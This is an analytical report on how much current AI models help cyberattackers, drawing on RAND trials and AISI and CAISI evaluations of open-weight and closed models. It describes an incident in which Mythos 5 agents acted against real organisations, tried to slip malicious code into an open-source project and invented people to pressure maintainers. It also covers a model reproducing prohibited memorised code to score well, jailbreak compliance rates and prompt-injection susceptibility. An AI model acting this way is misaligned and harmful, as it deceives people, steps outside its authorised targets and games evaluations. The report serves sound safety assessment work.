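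The retest does not show that the trial was wrong. The trial measured how much a 2025 chatbot added to what a person could do, while the retest measured whether a 2026 agent could do the work with very little human help. The model and the software had changed, and so had the person's role, from carrying out the attack to supervising it. The retest also had no control group, and the people supervising the agent knew that every challenge had a solution.

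Even so, the retest is strong evidence about the challenges themselves. A control group matters most when an effect is small enough that chance or differences between people could explain it. Here the gap was very large, and RAND's researchers contributed so little that no plausible difference between them and the volunteers could explain it.

The retest does not establish how many novices could get the same result, which depends on how many can set up the agent and tell when it has stalled. If 60% of novices can do this and the agent then succeeds nine times in ten, about 54% would complete a chain that almost none could complete before. If only 10% can do it, the figure falls to 9%, which is still a large increase. Sperisen and colleagues concede that some non-technical people may find the installation daunting, but they expect this obstacle to shrink quickly, partly because a chatbot can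 explain the steps.

During the retest, one model found that a different model had already made progress on the same target and used that progress to save itself work. At least one run therefore did not begin with a clean machine, and the retest's total time and cost might have been somewhat higher if all of them had. However, the total cost was less than $20, and even several times that amount would not deter a criminal. RAND presents the incident as a warning to defenders, since an agent might exploit whatever an earlier intruder left behind on a system that nobody fully repaired.

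As in most capture-the-flag exercises, nobody was defending the target systems. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders, who may themselves be using AI, because challenges of this kind are becoming too easy to reveal differences between models. They also think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". No unskilled person took part in the experiment, so this goes a little beyond its evidence, but it is a fair inference about machines with known flaws that an attacker can already reach.

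More recent government tests have also focused on what models can do alone. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and noted that a person steering the agent might improve the results, but it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. As agents improve, it may be more useful to measure how a beginner affects the agent's performance, since a beginner could also make the agent less effective by interrupting it or giving it a bad instruction.

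### What the trials imply for open weights

No government appears to have funded a published trial in which people attempted cyberattacks with an open-weight model. Meta's study used such a model, but a company paid for the study and the model is now long out of date. Developers of newer open models have not run similar trials. Reflection AI recruited people for its biology trial but relied on 50 automated challenges to judge whether its Beam model would help cyberattackers. It describes some of the hardest as "a meaningful proxy for cyber-offensive uplift", although it accepts that a high score would not prove uplift in the real world. A low score would not rule out uplift either, because a model that gets stuck halfway through a challenge may still explain an error message well enough for a person to carry on.

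Any conclusion about people who use open models therefore has to start from RAND's results with closed ones, and the most obvious difference is refusals. Half of the participants with AI met a refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. That is a fifth of everyone with AI, or about 16 people. Someone using an open model with its refusals removed would not lose time to these follow-ups.

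Refusals probably lowered the estimate of uplift, though perhaps not by much. If novices met refusals as often as everyone else, and the fifth who had to ask repeatedly got no benefit from AI, then the 18-point gain on the easiest chain came entirely from the other four-fifths and would have been 22.5 points without refusals. This figure is only a rough guide. It may be too high, since most of those who asked repeatedly presumably got some useful answers, or too low, since it ignores anyone who gave up after a single refusal.

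Refusals cannot be the main reason participants with AI failed the harder chains, because half of them were never refused and nearly all of that half failed too. They may have avoided refusals only because they never got far enough to ask for anything alarming. The simpler explanation is that the chatbots of 2025 were not good enough for these participants to succeed with them.

An older experiment suggests that refusals hinder novices more than skilled people. *Hacking with AI* (2024), from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, describes cyber war games in June 2023 that compared ChatGPT with search engines. Safeguards seemed to make ChatGPT less useful to novices who wanted general instructions for hacking, though even they found ways around them. A skilled person can ask for a short script that might have an innocent use, which looks less suspicious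 than a request for a complete attack plan. If the same holds for current models, removing the refusals would help beginners most. RAND's summary of the later trial does not break refusals down by skill, so it neither supports nor undermines this.

Volunteers in an approved study also presumably had little reason to fear being banned or reported. A criminal who uses a closed model for weeks runs both risks, and may get less out of it than RAND's participants did in a few hours.

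In other ways, an open model might have helped RAND's participants less. The closed models in the trial were among the best available in 2025, and open models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones. Participants also did not have to find a machine that could run a very large model. An open model without refusals could therefore have produced a result somewhat above or below RAND's in late 2025, and the trial does not show which.

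Open models have since improved so much that the trial is a poor guide to what they can do. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performs similarly on its narrow cyber tasks to Opus 4.6, one of the two models RAND used in its retest. Similar scores on narrow tasks make it likely that GLM-5.2 could complete at least some of the same attack chains, though they do not guarantee it. The failures of people with 2025 chatbots are therefore no reason to think that novices would fail with a current open model running as an agent. RAND could test part of this directly by giving GLM-5.2 the same challenges and simple prompts, which would probably cost far less than another trial with 157 people.

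## Automated tests of open-weight models in simulated attacks

Automated tests take far less time than trials with human participants. AISI and CAISI published results for Kimi K3 a week after its launch, whereas RAND's trial took months. Nearly all the direct evidence on current open-weight models therefore comes from automated tests, which measure only what a model can do on its own.

### How a test runs

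The model acts as an agent inside a virtual machine. CAISI runs its agents with Inspect, testing software that AISI built and made public. Inspect gives the model a goal, such as retrieving a hidden string from another machine, and tools such as a command line. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, and Inspect runs the command and sends back the output. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times without anyone stepping in. The run ends when the model submits the right string or uses up its budget.

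AISI sets the budget as a number of tokens per attempt. A model rereads the whole conversation at every round, so CAISI uses a weighted count in which repeated text counts for little:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens, receives 500,000 tokens of new text and takes in 20 million tokens in total, counting text it rereads. Its weighted count is 200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000, or 715,000. CAISI allows a weighted count of one million for each of its hard capture-the-flag challenges.

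AISI found that raising the budget changes the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve and how fast the best models seem to be improving. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers stopped the model too early.

Results also vary by chance because a model may take a different approach each time, so testers repeat each task and usually report the average success rate. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). The average is the better guide when a failed attempt would alert the victim, but one success may be enough for a criminal who can practise on a private copy of the software.

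Developers run similar tests themselves, but they choose which results to publish. DeepSeek reported that its V4 Pro model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI, which had committed to its benchmarks in advance, found that the model performed more like the older GPT-5. Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2.

### Tests of single skills

AISI's narrow tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking into a website, working out what a compiled program does or defeating weak encryption. To compare open-weight models with older closed ones, AISI used 70 of the 96 tasks in the full suite: 18 at the technical non-expert level, 25 at apprentice, 19 at practitioner and 8 at expert. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

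GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6 at all four levels. It also matched GPT-5.3-Codex, another of the best closed models from early 2026, while DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the slightly older Opus 4.5. The comparison at expert level is rough because one task accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the score. But the overall matches held when AISI used the full suite and allowed 50 million tokens per task. The smaller token budget may have lowered the scores, but it doesn't seem to have changed which closed models the open ones resembled.

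Results were similar on CAISI's 285 hard challenges, which were drawn from a training platform at Arizona State University. GPT-5.5 solved 71%, Opus 4.6 46% and GLM-5.2 39%. CAISI estimated from a subset of the challenges that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve 32%. Chance could explain the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is too large for that.

Open-weight models were much weaker at the start of 2025. DeepSeek R1 scored 17% in CAISI's tests on Cybench, an older set of capture-the-flag challenges. DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, both released later that year, scored 40%, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 50%.

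### An attack on a whole network

The 32-step simulation that AISI used for Kimi K3, called "The Last Ones", tests whether a model can combine such skills. The simulated network has about 20 machines in four sub-networks, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI runs each model ten times and reports the average number of steps the model completes.

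GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than even Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models at cyber tasks when Anthropic released it. V4-Pro had matched the stronger Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks, so success on those tasks does not guarantee that a model can sustain a long attack. However, AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has only a few simulated networks.

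AISI could not tell from the step counts whether a model stalled because it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going. This matters because a beginner could restart an agent that had lost track of its plan but could not supply missing expertise. Researchers could investigate by reading the transcripts of stalled runs or by giving the agent a hint where it stopped.

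### What an attack costs to run

A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices. It also found that on narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

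V4-Pro is cheap partly because most of the tokens in a long run are text the model has already read. According to CAISI, in May 2026 DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input but $0.0145 per million for text it had stored from earlier rounds.

Whether an open-weight model saves money, and how much, also depends on which model it is compared with. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper American model of similar overall ability, and found that V4 Pro cost from 53% less to 41% more, depending on the benchmark. In 2025, CAISI had found that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. The advertised prices are for the developer's own service, so running a model privately may cost a different amount.

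Even a price of $85 would hardly deter someone attacking a single business. Price matters more to someone who wants to attack a thousand networks, since one run against each would cost $85,000 with Opus and $1,190 with V4-Pro. The average cost of a completed attack is the cost of a run divided by the success rate, so a model that costs $46 per run and succeeds one time in ten costs $460 per success. V4-Pro stalled so early on The Last Ones that its low price would have been little use for an attack of that kind.

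### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. A real attacker is in much the same position when a fix has been released but not everyone has installed it.

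Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The benchmark has 16 milestones for each of 41 vulnerabilities, from triggering a crash to taking full control. The score is the share of all milestones that a model reached, not the share of vulnerabilities it could exploit. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 vulnerabilities. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported from the institutes' chart that these closed models had an average score of 76.2%.

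Kimi K3 failed 41 times out of 41, so its true success rate on such vulnerabilities is unlikely to have been above about 7%. GLM-5.2's score is a little less certain, because CAISI had measured it at 21.4% earlier in July. Kimi K3's eight-point lead in the joint test is larger than the difference between GLM-5.2's two scores, so it was probably a real improvement.

Most criminals do not need to write a browser exploit. An extortionist attacking an accountancy firm can get in with a stolen password, and the rest of the attack is much more like The Last Ones than like writing an exploit. Kimi K3 completed that simulation in one run out of ten, which is a very imprecise measure of its true success rate (95% confidence interval about 0.3% to 45%). The best closed models averaged 28.5 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3, and finished six or seven runs in ten. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 finished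 three, but with so few runs its lead over Kimi K3 could be luck.

A modest improvement in the next open-weight model could greatly increase the number of completed attacks. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that finished one run in ten would succeed at each step 93.1% of the time (0.931³² ≈ 0.1). Raising that to 98.4% would let it finish six runs in ten. Real steps differ in difficulty, and models tend to fail at particular ones, so completed attacks could increase even more suddenly if a new model solved the step that stopped the old one.

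### Tests since the summer of 2026

AISI planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public. By the end of October 2026, its list of publications included no such test, nor any other cyber test of an open-weight model since July. CAISI published one more cyber test on 17 September, of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems.

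Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, published its own test on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

Private companies have also tested GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues did so at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos for fear of misuse. The company has an interest in portraying a rival's open model as dangerous, but no obvious interest in showing that it nearly matches Mythos.

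GLM-5.3 was further behind on long attacks. The security company Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage scenarios that drew on real incidents, and it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a different test. DeepSeek V4-Pro had shown the same weakness in AISI's tests, where it did much better on narrow tasks than on a whole network.

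Other companies have found smaller gaps. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test in which a firm called A Security built new web applications with 14 planted flaws in each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, a difference of one flaw. DeepSeek was also much cheaper, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $10.49 for GLM-5.3 and between $9.54 and $31.85 for the closed models. These costs cover only the agents that exploited the flaws, so a complete scan would cost more.

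The testing company Vals had AI models attack simulated corporate networks, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks at $2 to $3 per attack. Daybreak, an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners, completed 81%. If government tests produce similar results, cheap open models are now nearly as capable as closed ones for some kinds of attack.

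### How far safeguards impeded the testers

Refusals barely affected the government tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mostly ones that involved reverse engineering, which means working out how a compiled program operates. Kimi K3 attempted both of its tests despite its safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of its ten attack-code tasks from ExploitBench, each up to 300 messages long. GLM-5.3 also refused nothing in Irregular's tests.

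In September 2025, CAISI reported on three DeepSeek models and four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The American models in the wider evaluation included gpt-oss, whose weights are public, so the gap may be due more to how the developers trained their models than to whether they published them.

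The announcement also had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that "American AI dominates". This purpose may have influenced which comparisons got attention, but it is no reason to doubt a gap as large as 94% versus 8%.

GLM-5.2's refusals were much more reliable the following year. CAISI tried 30 malicious cyber requests with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best, and the jailbreak tended to make the model's answers less detailed. The two evaluations used different requests and models, so the change is hard to measure, but Chinese open-weight models clearly don't have to refuse as weakly as they did in 2025. The improvement may not have lasted, because Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts, using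 simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

Because people can remove the refusals, CAISI treats such results as a lower bound on how easily they can misuse an open-weight model.

CAISI's 2025 evaluation also found that agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions inserted into their work. This mainly endangers legitimate users. It might even help defenders, who could plant text on a network to distract an intruder's agent.

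### What the simulations leave out

The Last Ones has no defenders, security software or penalties for setting off alarms, which makes the models look more dangerous than they would be on a monitored network. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and expelling the intruder at each of the 32 steps, only 19% of otherwise successful attacks would go undetected (0.95³²). A model's success rate would then fall from 60% to about 12%, and Kimi K3's would fall from 10% to about 2%.

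The designers also built in a route to the end, which a real network may not have. This matters less for the best closed models, since OpenAI's latest ones have broken into AISI's Zero Energy range, which has automated protection and no planted route. But nobody has published results for an open-weight model on that range. The agent also starts with access to the network, which leaves out an important obstacle, though a criminal can buy access from a broker.

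Models can also score higher when they remember the test material. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities that testers had added to open-source programs. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what the testers changed, but this would not reveal most real flaws, because they are usually part of the original. In some runs, the remembered code only supported something the model had already found, so memory may have inflated the scores by much less than 80%.

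GLM-5.3 also reproduced memorised code, which Irregular had explicitly prohibited. Cheating also affects closed models. In July 2026, AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score that counts only correct answers can therefore overstate a model's skill, so testers need to read at least some of the transcripts.

Other limits of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance and thinks its results are probably slight underestimates. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place. Neither institute trained the models further for hacking, as a well-funded criminal group could. The agents also worked without human help, and the simulated networks had no real employees to trick.

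These underestimates matter particularly for open-weight models, because people can keep improving the model and the software around it for years after release, so a score from the first week is closer to a minimum than a maximum. Most of the overestimates, however, affect open and closed models similarly. The tests are therefore better at ranking models than at predicting how many real attacks would succeed.

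The missing defenders matter more for some victims than for others. A bank has people watching its network at all hours, and AISI acknowledged in a statement carried by Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* that its evidence does not show how models would perform against defended enterprise systems. An accountancy firm with forty computers may have nobody watching, particularly at night, so The Last Ones may not be so unrealistic for a firm like that.

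### The July 2026 incident and the move towards offline tests

Such tests can also endanger people outside the laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes a late-July evaluation in which seven models attempted a challenge 122 times in all. AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the classifiers that developers use to block misuse.

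In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. These were nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The investigation found no resulting harm.

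The instructions partly caused this behavior. They named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits but, according to OpenAI, did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. AISI does not think this fully explains the behavior, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

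Both models were closed, and AISI stresses that the configurations it tested are not available to the public. With an open-weight model, anyone can create similar conditions by connecting an agent to the internet with no classifier and nobody watching. As of October 2026, The Straits Times reported no evidence that Chinese-powered agents had independently escaped their operators' control. If a capable open model behaved like Mythos 5, a novice who aimed it at one company might also attack strangers without intending to or even knowing.

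AISI now requires a specific reason before it gives agents internet access, which used to be the default in its cyber tests. It is also adding tighter controls to its simulated networks, monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and checks that each task has a solution. Some future tests may still allow limited internet access.

Testing agents offline could make their scores either less or more accurate. An agent may do worse than it would in a real attack because it cannot download tools or read manuals, although testers can supply common tools in advance. It will also do worse if it cannot look up published solutions, but its score will then be more accurate. Even offline, an agent can still use solutions that its model has memorised.

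Scores from before and after the change may not be comparable, so AISI may need to retest some older models. That is easy with an open-weight model, since the original files remain available, but it may be impossible with a closed model that the developer has withdrawn.

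## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the time from a closed model's release to the release of an open-weight model with similar ability on automated tests. AISI treats this lag as preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses and fix them before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. AISI and CAISI calculate the lag differently, and their figures for 2026 models range from four to eight months.

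### Matching models by their scores

AISI measures the lag by running its cyber tests on an open-weight model, finding the closed model with the most similar scores, and counting the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, released in February, on narrow tasks, a lag of four months. On simulated networks it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI therefore reports an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025.

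The headline omits one result that suggests a longer lag. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had never led on cyber tasks, so its lag on that simulation must be longer than seven months. AISI picked these two models because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model of its time, so most others are presumably further behind.

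Matching requires few assumptions but gives only a rough estimate of the lag. There may be no closed model of exactly the right ability, and the estimate applies only to the day the open-weight model is released. Closed models keep improving after that, so criminals who are slow to switch models are further behind than the published lag suggests. By December 2026, anyone still using GLM-5.2 had the equivalent of a ten-month-old closed model.

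Kimi K3, which came out a month after GLM-5.2, averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones in the test by UK AISI and CAISI. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* gives an average of 16 for Opus 4.6. By that measure, Kimi K3 reached Opus 4.6's level five months later. AISI ran Kimi K3 only ten times, so a one-step difference means little, but the two models were clearly close.

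Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar delay on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of them. Closed models first solved some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so some months later. Comparing the dates of first successes tends to understate the lag, because a model that succeeds once may still fail far more often than the models that succeeded before it. Irregular found that the best closed models were still clearly more reliable over long operations.

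### Fitting one scale to many tasks

CAISI borrows a method from exam design called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In this formula, θ (theta) is a model's ability, δ (delta) is a task's difficulty and p is the chance that the model solves the task. The function σ converts the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimates θ and δ by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks.

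The formula becomes simpler when it is written in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800:

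odds ratio = 10^((1260 − 800) / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the ratio lies somewhere between about 11 and 18.

Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so a model with fourteen times the odds succeeds less than fourteen times as often. GPT-5.5 would solve 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, 61% of those it solves one time in ten, and about 12% of those it solves one time in a hundred. The gap in success rates is widest on tasks that V4 Pro solves only occasionally.

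CAISI converts points into months by plotting scores against release dates and fitting one trend line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones. The American line was about eight months ahead. V4 Pro also performed much like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro came out in the same month, so if American progress had been steady, a gain of 460 points in eight months would mean about 58 points, or 39% better odds, each month. But progress comes in jumps, and a straight line can misjudge the lag just after one.

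### Why the two institutes disagree

The institutes disagree mostly because they test different subjects. AISI measured the lag on cyber tasks alone. In its evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so four-fifths of the score did not directly measure hacking ability.

CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2 gives separate lags for overall ability and cyber ability. The model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. Its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. AISI had also matched it to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. Because the two institutes used different tasks, their agreement is good evidence that the four-month figure is about right for that kind of work.

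The choice of benchmarks matters within the other subjects too. On three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, so those tests barely distinguished the two models. The gap was much wider on abstract reasoning (46% against 79%) and on PortBench, a test of translating programs into other programming languages (44% against 78%). CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 included no results for abstract reasoning, which may partly explain why that model's overall lag was shorter.

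AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. This made little difference for the models of 2026, because the best open-weight models were Chinese and the best closed ones were American. But an American open-weight model as good as GPT-5.5 would have eliminated the lag AISI measured without changing the one CAISI measured. AISI's comparison is the relevant one for judging what a criminal can download.

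Token budgets could also affect the lag if either open-weight or closed models make better use of long runs. But AISI's matches between the two groups held when it allowed far more tokens, so the budget probably explains little of the lag on narrow tasks.

#### Objections to CAISI's figure

DeepSeek's published results imply a lag of only about two months. CAISI, an American government office, might be suspected of choosing tests on which a Chinese model would do badly, but it says it fixed its benchmarks in advance. It also gave all the models the same kind of agent software, controlled their token budgets, and ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends.

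This is a good answer to the charge that CAISI picked its tests after seeing the scores. The tests could still have happened to suit American models from the start, and outsiders cannot check PortBench because CAISI keeps it private so that developers cannot train on it, deliberately or by accident.

Z.ai has also rated its models more highly than CAISI did. The company placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By that score alone, GLM-5.3 would not lag at all, but NIST put it about four months behind. CyberGym tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities, some of which may have been described in their training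 data.

CAISI's formula gives each model one ability score, which, like any single scale, assumes that tasks hard for one model are hard for all. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, so it may be much better at hacking than its general ability suggests. If so, averaging over all subjects understates how useful the model is to an attacker. CAISI's separate cyber scores reduce this problem, but they still combine attack-code development with other skills, except Kimi K3's, which came from attack-code development alone.

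### What a month of lag is worth

A third method measures how long a task a model can handle. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes at a given rate, usually 50%. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a 2026 study by Lyptus Research that applied this measure to hacking. According to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, ten offensive security professionals helped estimate how long people would need for the study's 291 tasks. The best closed models of early 2026 had a horizon of 3.2 hours, and GLM-5, an earlier model from Z.ai, was 5.7 months behind.

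That figure falls in the middle of AISI's range, although the study used different tasks. The horizons depend heavily on the token budget. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers allowed ten million tokens instead of two million.

Time horizons also show how much ability a lag represents. If the best closed models' horizon doubles at a steady rate, then:

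closed model's horizon ÷ open model's horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Lyptus found that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. GLM-5 trailed the best closed models by the same 5.7 months, so it could handle tasks that take an expert roughly an hour and a half, about half as long as the tasks those models could handle.

AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon of leading models was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. A model with half the leader's horizon is eight months behind at the first rate and 4.7 months behind at the second. The lag could therefore fall from eight months to under five even if open-weight models still had half the leader's horizon. However, the February estimate covered all progress since late 2024. If 4.7 months was already the right figure for 2025, open-weight models have narrowed the gap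 in capability.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend by a wide margin, so being a month behind probably means a larger gap in ability than it did in early 2026. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* estimates that Kimi K3 is at least four months behind the best closed models overall, and most likely six. The post adds that this lag is fewer months than before, but that more progress now happens in each month.

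Testing open and closed models side by side compares them directly, without estimating the gap in months. Vals tested models on simulated company networks, where a DeepSeek model scored 73% and OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model scored 81%. In one scenario, the model had to break into a network through a public website, and in the other it had to compromise one company to reach another. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that on the second, harder network, the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model completed 21.

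The Geek describes the overall scores as averages of the two tests. If both tests counted equally, DeepSeek scored about 78% on the easier network, slightly ahead of OpenAI's 75%, and 68% on the harder one, well behind OpenAI's 87%. Two networks are a small sample, but AISI's results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro show the same pattern, with open-weight models closest on short tasks and furthest behind on long ones. DeepSeek was also far cheaper, at $2 or $3 in tokens per attack, compared with $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol.

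### From RAND's closed models to open ones

In RAND's retest, an agent running on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 solved every challenge. Applying that result to novices with open-weight models requires assuming that an open-weight model with scores similar to Opus 4.6's would perform as well in the agent, and that a novice working alone could run the agent as well as the researchers did.

The first step is better supported, since both institutes matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6. On CAISI's hard capture-the-flag challenges, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Opus 4.6 scored 46%, so Opus's odds of success were about 1.3 times GLM-5.2's. If Opus answered each question in a ten-question attack chain correctly 95% of the time, CAISI's formula would give GLM-5.2 about 93.5% on each question. Opus would then finish the whole chain in 60% of attempts and GLM-5.2 in 51%.

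The gap on any one task is probably somewhat larger than those averages imply, because mixing easy and hard tasks hides part of it. If Opus had twice GLM-5.2's odds of finishing a task, GLM-5.2 would finish 37% of the time, which would still be enough for a criminal who can start again after a failure.

This reasoning is weakest for long attacks, because GLM-5.2 fell behind Opus 4.6 partway through The Last Ones. RAND's chains fall between a narrow task and a full network attack, and are probably closer to the narrow tasks because the agent needed so little time for them. Kimi K3 strengthens the reasoning because it got about as far as Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, but AISI has not published Kimi K3's scores on the narrow tasks.

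A competent person with a current open-weight model could therefore very probably complete at least some of RAND's chains. This doesn't mean that most novices could, because Claude Code works with Anthropic's models as soon as someone installs it, whereas a novice with an open-weight model must also find a host for it and connect it to suitable agent software. It also doesn't show what would happen on networks with people defending them, or how much the release of GLM-5.2 added to what criminals could do, given that they could already try to misuse Opus 4.6.

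Repeating RAND's retest with GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would replace the first step with direct evidence. If a model succeeded in all ten runs, its true success rate would very probably be above 70%. The second step needs a randomised trial in which novices use an open-weight model as an agent. Only the trial would measure uplift, but the retest is so cheap that there is little reason to keep relying on matched scores.

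### Zero Energy

The best closed models have meanwhile moved well beyond The Last Ones. In December 2026, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* reported results on Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no route to the goal deliberately built in. Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI built it over five months with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

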